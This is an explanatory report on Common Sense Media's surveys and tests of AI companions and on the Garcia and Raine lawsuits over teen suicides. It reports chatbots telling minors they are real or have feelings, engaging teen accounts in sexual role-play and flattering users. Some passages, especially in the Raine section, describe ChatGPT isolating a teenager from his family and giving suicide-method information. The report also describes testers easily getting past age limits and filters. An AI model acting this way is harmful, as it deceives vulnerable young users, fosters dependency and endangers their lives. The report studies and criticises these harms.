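# Child safety advocates and litigants on personlike AI companions for minors

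## Common Sense Media's teen survey and its advice against AI companions for under-18s

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend, a romantic partner, a confidant or a fictional character. Some companies build products for this purpose. Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to ones made by other people, while Replika and Nomi offer customisable friends and partners. A general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT also becomes a companion when a user starts confiding in it. Since 2024, the American advocacy group Common Sense Media and several bereaved parents have argued that minors should stay away from such chatbots, and the argument has moved from product reviews into courtrooms and state legislatures.

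Common Sense Media objects mainly to chatbots that are personlike, meaning that they present themselves as having feelings, opinions, a life or a real relationship with the user. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, the group's senior director of AI programs listed some of the features that make a chatbot personlike: personal pronouns, descriptions of feelings, expressions of opinion, constant validation, and follow-up questions that prolong the chat. A persona adds a name and character traits. Memory of earlier conversations makes the exchange feel like a continuing relationship.

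Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI attributes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, partly to human feedback. People tend to prefer replies that match their own views, so a model that learns from their preferences becomes more likely to agree with them. Companion apps collect more of this feedback from each user through upvotes and downvotes, which shifts the companion's behaviour further towards that user's taste.

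Common Sense Media is a San Francisco nonprofit that rates and reviews media and technology for parents and teachers. Its founder and chief executive, Steyer, writes in *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids' Friends* (2025) that it has done this work for more than 20 years. The group also supports legislation to ban companions for minors, as it announced in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release for its survey. It published its advice against companions on 30 April 2025, the day interviewing for the survey began, so the advice was not based on the survey's results. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the institute that now runs its product tests takes funding from the makers of some of the products but keeps sole control over what it publishes.

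### The 2025 survey

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed them between 30 April and 14 May 2025. It drew 719 of the teens from a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling households, and the other 341 from a commercial panel without random selection. NORC then weighted the combined sample to match the national population. The margin of error is plus or minus 4.2 percentage points, though Robb and Mann add that statisticians have no agreed way to calculate one for a mixed sample.

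Before answering, the teens read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with", with Character.AI and Replika as examples. Under this definition, ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could also count if used as companions, but homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants did not. The headline figure came from a question about how often the teens interacted with AI companions.

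Seventy-two percent of the teens surveyed had used an AI companion at least once. Fifty-two percent used one at least a few times a month, which Robb and Mann call regular use, and 13% used one daily. Users most often said they found companions entertaining (30%) or were curious about the technology (28%). Fewer wanted advice (18%) or valued having something always available to talk to (17%).

Several of the more worrying percentages describe only users, and are lower for teenagers in general. Robb and Mann report that 33% of users had chosen to talk to a companion instead of a real person about something important or serious. That is about 250 of the 758 users, or about 24% of all 1,060 respondents. The same conversion applies to the other questions that only users answered.

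| Answer | Share of the 758 users | Share of all 1,060 teens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a companion over a person for a serious conversation | 33% | 24% |
| Felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% | 24% |
| Shared personal or private information | 24% | 17% |
| Used in real life a social skill practised with a companion | 39% | 28% |
| Spent more time with companions than with friends | 6% | 4% |

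Of the 33% who had taken a serious matter to a companion, about half had done so only once or twice, and 4% of users did so frequently. Most of the discomfort users reported was also occasional.

Robb and Mann report the figures on trust and satisfaction for all 1,060 teens, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so they don't describe users alone. Half of the teens distrusted companions' information or advice, 27% trusted it somewhat, and 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely. Teens aged 13 and 14 were more trusting than older teens (27% against 20%). Conversations with companions were less satisfying than those with real friends for 67% of teens, about as satisfying for 21%, and more satisfying for 10%. Common Sense Media adds the last two figures together in its publicity to get "about one in three".

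The published results don't show how users alone answered. If every non-user answered "less satisfying", then the 31% who rated companions at least as highly as friends were all users, and they make up about 43% of users. If every non-user instead rated companions at least as highly as friends, the share among users falls to about 4%. The true share is probably closer to the higher figure, since a teen who has never tried a companion has little reason to rate one above a friend.

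In Common Sense Media's press release, Steyer said the findings showed a generation "replacing human connection with machines". The survey results provide little support for that claim. Eighty percent of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 68% spent much more. Robb and Mann wrote that most teens approach companions pragmatically, and based their concern on the minority who don't.

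### How much weight the 72% can bear

The definition was hard for a 13-year-old to apply. Someone who uses ChatGPT for history homework and occasionally chats with it about the weekend has to decide whether those chats make it a companion. Robb and Mann list this difficulty as a limitation, since some respondents may have counted ordinary AI use, which would inflate the figure.

Other surveys suggest that this happened on some scale. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teens of the same ages that autumn. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 64% used AI chatbots of any kind, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Companions should be a subset of chatbots, yet Common Sense's figure for companions was eight points higher, even though its survey took place five months earlier and use was growing. The combined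 margin of error is about 5.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in wording and in the two panels probably account for much of it.

The two surveys largely agree when they ask about particular uses. McClain and colleagues found that 16% of teens had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In Robb and Mann's survey, 18% used companions for conversation or social practice and 12% for emotional or mental health support. Nine percent treated one as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious interaction. Overall, 33% picked at least one social or relational use, including role-play. That is a much better estimate of companionship in the ordinary sense than 72%, which is closer to the share of teens who had ever tried talking to an AI system.

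Common Sense Media has since asked more concrete questions. Its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which it calls a census, is a sample survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, conducted in March 2026 with a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. The main report gives no figure for companion use, but 37% of the children who used AI, equal to about 32% of all children surveyed, said they had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Among users, the share rose with age, from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17.

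Those numbers don't reliably show a rise from the 12% of 2025, because mentioning a quarrel with a friend to a chatbot once is less involved than using it for emotional support, and the surveys covered different ages. In the same census, 56% of children said they would first approach a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or below out of 10, however, 16% would start with the chatbot.

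### The April 2025 risk assessment

Common Sense Media based its advice on product testing. Its researchers worked with psychiatrists at Brainstorm, a Stanford School of Medicine laboratory for mental health innovation, to test Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion products. They opened accounts posing as teenagers and adults, and steered text and voice conversations towards topics such as sex, violence, self-harm, drugs and abusive relationships. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), which announced the results, recommends that nobody under 18 use these products.

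Testers easily got past age limits and drew sexual role-play, racial stereotypes and dangerous advice out of the companions. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law* (2025) reports that Darja Djordjevic, one of the Stanford doctors, said she was surprised by how quickly conversations turned sexually explicit. The detailed report on Character.AI, the only product in the group that accepted teenagers, is more mixed than the announcement. In text chats with teen accounts, the filters blocked many sexual prompts, and obvious signs of self-harm generally brought up a crisis line or another suitable reply. Some testers found that these protections almost disappeared in voice mode.

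The finding most relevant to the problem of personlike AI is that, on every test account, the companions more than once produced messages claiming to be real, to have feelings or to do the things people do. They also stated clearly many times that they were not human. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old asked one companion whether it ever dreamed about the user, it replied yes, "quite often". A notice under every chat stated that users were talking to an AI and should treat everything as fiction, but the testers reported that they soon stopped noticing it.

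Common Sense Media grades products on eight principles, such as safety, fairness and support for human connection, and gives each product an overall risk level: minimal, low, moderate, high or unacceptable. Character.AI was rated "unacceptable" overall, although its grades on the separate principles ranged from moderate upwards. An earlier version of *How we conduct AI risk assessments* includes the grid used to set risk levels, based on how likely a harm is and how serious its consequences would be. A harm with "severe" consequences is rated "unacceptable" once raters consider it "infrequent" rather than "unlikely", but the page doesn't define either word numerically. A product can therefore get the worst rating for a harm that rarely happens. This is defensible when the harm is a danger to life, but parents would be wrong to take "unacceptable" to mean "usually harmful".

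This kind of testing looks for counterexamples. If a company maintains that its protections keep teen accounts away from sexual role-play, one reproducible transcript is enough to refute it, and the testers had many. But they could not establish how often teenagers who aren't trying to provoke the system encounter the same thing, because they chose the prompts, sometimes pressed on after a refusal, and published examples rather than counts. The rates the group does offer have the same limitation. Torney told the Senate that Meta's chatbot intervened appropriately in only about one in five conversations with clear self-harm content, but testers had scripted those conversations.

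Surveys come closer to measuring how often children actually get inappropriate replies. In the 2026 census, 17% of children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and 8% said it had happened more than once. Only a third of the children who reported this had told a trusted adult about the most recent time. Self-reported figures can be too high or too low, and Robb and Mann reasonably point out that a teenager may not recognise an inappropriate reply as inappropriate.

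No child took part in Common Sense Media's test conversations, so the tests could not show harm to children. For evidence of harm, the group pointed to outside cases, above all the death by suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user whose mother had sued the company.

### Benefits, harms and the case for precaution

In its Character.AI report, Common Sense Media challenges two studies that companion developers like to cite. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* followed people for one week. Loneliness fell most on the first day, and a control group that used no companion showed a similar pattern, so less of the improvement can be credited to the companion. *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* surveyed students who had used Replika for more than a month and found better outcomes. The researchers collected those answers in late 2021, when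 Replika's maker had not programmed it to initiate intimate relationships. In Common Sense Media's own tests, Replika initiated such a relationship, or signalled that it was open to one, almost immediately. The study also has a selection problem, because people who keep an app for a month are disproportionately people who like it.

The group contrasts these with a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot. This finding deserves the same scrutiny, since lonelier people may have chatted for longer. Common Sense Media presents none of the three as a study of minors, so applying any of their results to 14-year-olds requires an assumption about how adolescents differ.

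In the 2026 census, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Average happiness, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 7.9 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never used AI. According to the report, a single survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonelier, lonely children turn to AI, or something else drives both. Age could be one such factor, since 30% of 16- and 17-year-olds used AI daily, compared with 17% of children aged 9 to 12. The survey also counted everything from search summaries to homework tutors as AI, so these associations are weak evidence about companions in particular.

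Companions may also have benefits. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of users said they had used a social skill in real life after practising it with a companion, most often starting a conversation. Girls reported this more than boys (45% against 34%). These findings are also self-reported, with no comparison group. The risk assessment lists other possible benefits, including creative play and a place to raise subjects that a teenager isn't ready to discuss with anyone at home.

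Common Sense Media argues that the uncertainty favours caution. Nina Vasan, who founded the Stanford laboratory, called companions "a potential public mental health crisis requiring preventive action" in Common Sense Media's announcement. Robb and Mann add that when most teenagers have tried a product, harm to even a small percentage of them affects a large number of people. The group also contends that a parent can't allow the good uses without the bad, because the same character that helps a shy 15-year-old rehearse an apology will also play a jealous boyfriend a few messages later.

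How persuasive this is depends on what teenagers would give up. The many who use companions out of curiosity would lose very little. This is less clear for isolated children, who rely on AI more. In the census, 48% of AI users who found it hard to make friends had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who did not find it hard. If companions help anyone, they may help these children, whom the group also considers most at risk. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when it rests on the products' failure, in spring 2025, to reliably keep sexual and dangerous material from accounts registered to minors. The evidence the group cites is not enough to show that simulated friendship in itself damages development.

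Robb and Mann would keep this advice in place until developers adopt age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age) that goes beyond asking for a birth date, and redesign their products to remove manipulation and emotional dependency. A later slide presentation by Robb, also titled *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, still lists Character.AI, Replika and Nomi as unacceptable for minors and adds Meta's companions, although Character.AI had by then barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

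### General-purpose chatbots and mental health

In April 2025 Common Sense Media suggested that a teenager who wanted a non-judgmental listener might face less risk with a standard AI assistant than with a dedicated companion, but by November it advised against both. Between those dates, Torney widened the group's definition of AI companion to include chatbots like ChatGPT when people use them for emotional support, and told the Senate about Adam Raine, a teenager who confided in ChatGPT before his death by suicide.

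Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covers the autumn 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025) reports that the testing took four months. Researchers used teen accounts with the available protections switched on, except for Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults. Stanford psychiatrists used their clinical experience to write scenarios about conditions including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. Some scenarios consisted of a single explicit message, while others revealed symptoms gradually over a long conversation.

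The main result was that the chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide and self-harm much better than before, often with suitable scripted replies, but their performance dropped sharply in long conversations. There they missed symptoms spread over several messages, offered physical explanations for psychiatric warning signs and kept giving general advice when the situation called for a doctor or a parent. The group rated this use "unacceptable" for teens, a month after Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT as a whole "high risk", which is one level less severe.

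The design is better suited to its question than the April tests were, because the scenarios imitate how distressed teenagers talk instead of trying to break the product. It still measures replies rather than outcomes, and the report states that it did not evaluate real-world effects on teen mental health. Common Sense Media (2025) went further in its publicity, telling the press that "three in four teens use AI for companionship", including emotional and mental health support, and calling this one of the most common ways young people use AI. That claim is based on the 72% who had used a companion at least once, for any purpose, while 12% had named emotional or mental health support.

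## Garcia v. Character Technologies and Character.AI's restrictions on minors

Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida. Common Sense Media cited his death as evidence of harm. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had just rehired both founders. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, she described herself as the first person in the country to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide. The case settled before trial, so her account of what the app did to her son remains an allegation.

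### What Garcia alleged

According to Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday. App stores then rated it suitable for children 12 and over, and nothing at sign-up kept minors out. He talked mostly with characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys, or "Dany". The conversations became romantic and sexual, although he had mentioned his age in his chats. Within a couple of months he was withdrawn and spending more time alone in his room, and he quit his school basketball team. In late 2023 he started using his snack money to pay for the $9.99 monthly subscription.

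His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and recommended less time on social media. On 23 February 2024, after trouble at school, his parents took away his phone. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about Dany. On 28 February he died by suicide, shortly after the character urged him to "come home".

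Garcia also alleged that the character told Sewell it loved him and repeatedly brought up suicide after he expressed suicidal thoughts. She told the Senate that the chatbot never said it wasn't human or advised him to talk to someone who could help, and that the platform had no way to notify an adult.

The saved chats are better evidence than anyone's memory of them, but they are incomplete. Users can edit a character's replies, and some of the messages were labeled "edited". Garcia acknowledged that she could not tell whether the original wording had been more or less harmful. Her lawyers later reviewed more messages from the minutes before Sewell's death, but Garcia told the Senate that she could not read them because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

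The chats also cannot establish whether the app caused the decline of Garcia's son. She inferred that it did from the timing, the therapist's suspicion of some kind of addiction, and the content of the conversations. The sequence is consistent with her explanation, but he may also have been becoming ill for other reasons and relied on the app more as he got worse, and both could be true.

### Personlike design as the defect

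In product liability law, a design defect is a fault in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove that the defect existed and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Plaintiffs often support such a claim by describing a safer design the manufacturer could have chosen.

Garcia applied this framework to what she called "anthropomorphizing by design". The app shows three dots before a character replies, as messaging apps do when a person is typing. Characters stammer and write "Uhm". An optional voice feature gives them human tone and inflection. Many characters insist they are real people when users ask. Garcia argued that the service did not need these features, and that the company chose them because they kept people talking and produced more personal data.

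Character.AI displayed a notice that its characters were not real. To show that this was not enough, Garcia quoted a Google research paper that listed Shazeer and De Freitas among its authors. The paper acknowledged that people extend social expectations to humanlike systems "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". This is some of her best evidence because it suggests the founders knew about the effect before launching the app and had reason to doubt that a disclaimer would remove it.

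Garcia proposed that characters stop using "I", stop telling personal anecdotes, and admit to being software when asked. She also proposed that the company make its disclaimers more prominent, offer parental controls, and restrict explicit material or the whole product to adults. Some of these changes would be easy to adopt, such as having characters answer honestly when a user sincerely asks whether they are human. Others would more or less abolish the product, such as banning "I", because a fictional character can hardly hold a conversation without speaking in the first person.

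Garcia's side also tested whether users or the company controlled the characters. A tester opened an account as a 13-year-old and created a character whose instructions said she would never kiss or be sexual with anyone. After a few exchanges, the character kissed the tester. Garcia concluded that the company's model determined what characters did, whatever their creators wrote. This mattered because US law generally shields online services from liability for material their users supply.

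### Judge Conway's order of May 2025

In January 2025, the defendants filed motions to dismiss, which asked the judge to end the case early. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. According to Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), several youth-led groups opposed dismissal, arguing that a case this novel needed fact-finding first. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), filed on 21 May, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed.

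The company's main defence was the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to penalise speech, including through damages awarded by courts. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that it could assert this right for them, much as earlier courts had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of customers it barred from buying beer.

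The company still had to show that its characters' output was speech. It compared the characters to figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway replied that it had not explained how the characters were similarly expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform that hands content moderation to an AI tool is still making a human, expressive choice. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

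The company argued that product liability did not apply because it provided a service. Courts usually refuse to treat ideas and words as products, but a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a plaintiff blamed a crash on its design. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from the ideas expressed in it. The design complaints Conway listed included missing age checks and reporting tools, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms, so personlike design remained a possible defect.

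Google stayed in the case on two grounds. Garcia alleged that the founders first built the underlying model at Google, and that the app needed Google's specialised computing services to run. If true, this could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. She also alleged that Google's own researchers had identified the dangers of LaMDA, the chatbot model the founders developed there, which could support a claim that Google knowingly helped distribute a defective product. A Google spokesperson said that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, as Payne (2025) reported in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

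Conway also allowed claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The deceptive trade practices claim rested partly on Garcia's allegation that characters insisted they were real and that Sewell believed them. Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Under Florida law, such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact. The messages also went to Sewell, and Garcia was not present to see them. Conway postponed deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders.

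None of this established that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Conway held only that the company had not yet shown that its chatbots' output was speech, not that the output lacks First Amendment protection. Garcia's lawyers claimed more in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), which says that the outputs "are not protected speech" and that the model itself is a product.

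### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Free-speech advocates objected mainly to Conway's doubt that "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet litigation, called this "categorically" wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argued that stringing words together is speech, and that the only reasonable question for a court was who the speaker was. He thought the company had obscured that question by relying mainly on its users' rights rather than its own right to publish.

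The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) warned that if AI output is not speech, the Constitution places no limit on how the government regulates it. Officials could, for example, ban chatbots that criticise the administration, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF added that a chatbot's output can reflect expressive choices by the people who build and use it, so protecting that output doesn't require treating the machine as a speaker.

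The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues mainly from precedent. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors, reasoning that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) contends that chatbots do the same. It also objects that Barrett was discussing whether platforms make editorial choices about other people's posts, which it says has little to do with a user's right to receive newly generated text.

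Garcia had answered much of this before the order, in a filing that Law360 described in *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). She argued that a listener's right derives from a human speaker's, and that no human in the case claimed the characters' words as their own. She called the outputs "probabilistic computations" and argued that even if they were speech, the First Amendment would not protect obscene and manipulative messages that pushed a child towards suicide. She also argued that some of the alleged defects, such as the lack of age checks, were unrelated to what the characters said.

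The critics have the better argument on whether the output is speech. People read a chatbot's words for information, argument and stories, and a government that could freely censor those words would have a great deal of power over what its citizens learn. But winning this point would not have ended the lawsuit, because courts impose liability for some harmful speech, and Garcia's final argument, about design features that carry no message, would have remained.

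The strength of that argument depends on whether a chatbot's design can be separated from its content. Goldman considers the distinction illusory, because describing what is wrong with an app means describing what it does, and because its design is part of the developer's expression. This view is too sweeping for age checks and parental alerts, which a company can add without changing a word that an adult user reads. It is much more persuasive for personlike features. "I love you" and "I am real" are design choices because the company could train its model not to write them, but they also have meaning, and a court that penalised them would be penalising what the character said. The part of Garcia's case closest to Common Sense Media's objection was therefore also the most exposed to a First Amendment defence.

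Garcia's deceptive-practices claim offered a way around this, because the First Amendment gives little protection to a business that misleads customers about what it sells. Goldman answers that a character's lines are part of the entertainment, not marketing. That argument works better for an adult who chose to play along than for a 14-year-old who sincerely asks whether the character is real.

Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online. The following month, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites with a large share of sexual material. The decision does not settle the question for chatbots, but Goldman's argument no longer holds for all online services.

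Other objections were economic. Goldman warned that a company that supplies a model may stop letting others build on it if it is strictly liable for whatever they build. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, arguing that courts see the injury but not the diffuse benefits, so strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. Goldman's warning is a serious objection when the supplier has no say in the final product. McGinnis's argument is harder to apply to a claim about minors, because a company can protect them without withdrawing the product from everyone else.

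Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. Conway refused four requests to file outside briefs on that question, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025), and in July she denied permission to appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that one of her reasons was that the case would go forward even if the appeal court reversed her.

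### The settlement of January 2026

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants agreed to settle four other cases at the same time. The suits came from families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the agreements still needed final terms and court approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) notes that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

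The agreement ended the dispute without a verdict on whether the app caused Sewell's death or an appellate ruling on chatbots and speech. Conway's order is a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow. A settlement is poor evidence about the merits, since a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win, particularly one in which a jury would read a child's last messages.

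### Character.AI's changes for minors

By the time of the settlement, Character.AI had removed the feature at the centre of the case from minors' accounts. It did so in stages. Around July 2024, before Garcia sued, its app store rating rose from 12+ to 17+. On the day she sued, the company announced suicide-prevention resources and new guardrails for children.

In December 2024, when two Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18, with tighter limits on romantic and other sensitive content, and a notice after an hour of use. In March 2025 it added a weekly email telling parents how long their teenager had spent on the app and with which characters. The email left out the conversations, and the teenager had to set it up by entering a parent's address, so a child who was hiding the app, as Garcia alleged her son had done, could avoid it.

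These measures addressed content and parental awareness but did not change the simulated relationship. They were already in place when Common Sense Media rated the app unacceptable for minors in April 2025.

The company went much further on 29 October 2025, announcing that it would end open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with an AI character, for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. In place of chat it offered Stories, interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and a premise and then makes choices during the story. Teenagers could still make videos with characters. A story with set choices gives a character much less opportunity to act as a partner or confidant over several months.

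Character.AI explained the move by citing news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters work as intended. This reasoning is close to Common Sense Media's view that the format itself carries a risk, although Character.AI did not say it had found evidence of harm. Nolan reports that Character.AI described the move as setting "a precedent that prioritizes teen safety" and going further than its competitors.

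Character.AI also had other reasons to act. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children and teenagers. In another of the suits, a family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Nolan observes that the changes might protect the company from further legal action. The timing of the changes doesn't show which motive mattered most.

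The families' lawyers welcomed the ban only cautiously. They told *Fortune* that they worried about how the company would carry it out and how suddenly losing access would psychologically affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. Garcia alleged in her complaint that losing access to the character contributed to her son's despair, which gives the second concern some support. The shrinking daily limit partly addressed this concern, but less than four weeks is a short time to end what a teenager may experience as a close relationship.

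Whether the ban works depends on age assurance. The company said it would combine its own age prediction, which infers from behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor, with checks by outside firms such as Persona, an identity verification company. Such a system may wrongly lock out adults, who then have to prove their age, or it may miss minors. Missing minors matters more here, because Character.AI kept open-ended chat with personlike characters for adults. A 14-year-old misclassified as an adult can still have the kind of conversation the ban was meant to end, without the filters of the teen model.

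## Raine v. OpenAI and ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and a state law on chatbots is now named after him. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices afterwards and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their law firm, Edelson PC, set out the allegations in its *Complaint* (2025) and expanded them that October in its *First Amended Complaint*.

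OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a tool for many tasks, not as a friend. If the Raines are right, a teenager can end up with an AI companion without looking for one, and restrictions on apps like Character.AI would not have protected their son.

### From homework to confidant

According to the Raines, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. He also asked it about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he told it that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to keep talking. In December he brought up suicide. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT and had called it his "primary lifeline".

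The Raines allege that ChatGPT also drew Adam away from his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the version of him that he let people see, while it had seen everything. It went on, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend." Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to and said, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The Raines also allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods.

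The "still your friend" message is troubling because ChatGPT claims to know Adam better than his brother did. An ordinary content filter would probably not block it, since it contains nothing sexual and no dangerous instructions.

The Raines attribute this relationship to the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They blame its memory of personal details, which was on by default, its human-sounding empathy, its sycophancy, its tendency to prolong conversations and its constant availability. They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence of sycophancy. OpenAI was describing an update it released two weeks after Adam's death, so it is weak evidence about the version he used.

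### The claims and the figures

The lawsuit makes seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The fifth alleges violations of California's unfair competition law, partly on the ground that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. The last two are a wrongful-death claim for the parents' own loss and a survival action for the claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

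Under California law, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The Raines argue both. As evidence that a safer design was possible, they point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text while it continued conversations about suicide.

They also rely on counts from the chat logs and from OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for signs of harm. Edelson PC gives these figures for September 2024 to April 2025:

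| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scored above 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged messages scored above 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2–3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |

The comparison between the first two rows is less damning than it looks, because ChatGPT's replies are often much longer than the messages they answer, and a reply that directs someone to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The rise in flagged messages is better evidence, because OpenAI could have acted on it without interpreting any single remark. But the Raines acknowledge that the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored zero for self-harm risk. That suggests OpenAI's system failed to detect the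 danger at the critical moment, rather than that the company saw it and ignored it.

The Raines want the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent, automatically end conversations about suicide methods, and tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. They also ask for quarterly audits and warnings about psychological dependency. None of these measures would stop ChatGPT from telling a teenager that it is a friend. Garcia proposed that Character.AI's characters stop using "I", but the Raines cite ChatGPT's personlike features mainly to explain how their son came to depend on it.

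### The October 2025 amendment

On 22 October 2025 the Raines added the allegation that OpenAI had twice loosened its written rules on self-harm. The rules now appear in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave.

OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines listed self-harm among the inappropriate content that ChatGPT should refuse to produce, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. Under the Spec's mental health guidance, the model was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

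In *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025), the family's lawyers said the amendment changes their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. They will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, argued that OpenAI had given its model contradictory instructions by telling it to keep the conversation going but not to encourage self-harm.

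The history of the rules supports a narrower accusation than the Raines make. The Raines describe the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote defines self-harm as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. A teenager who says he feels hopeless is not asking for such content. As Ostrovsky notes, both later versions still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT did what the Raines allege, it broke the rules in force at the time.

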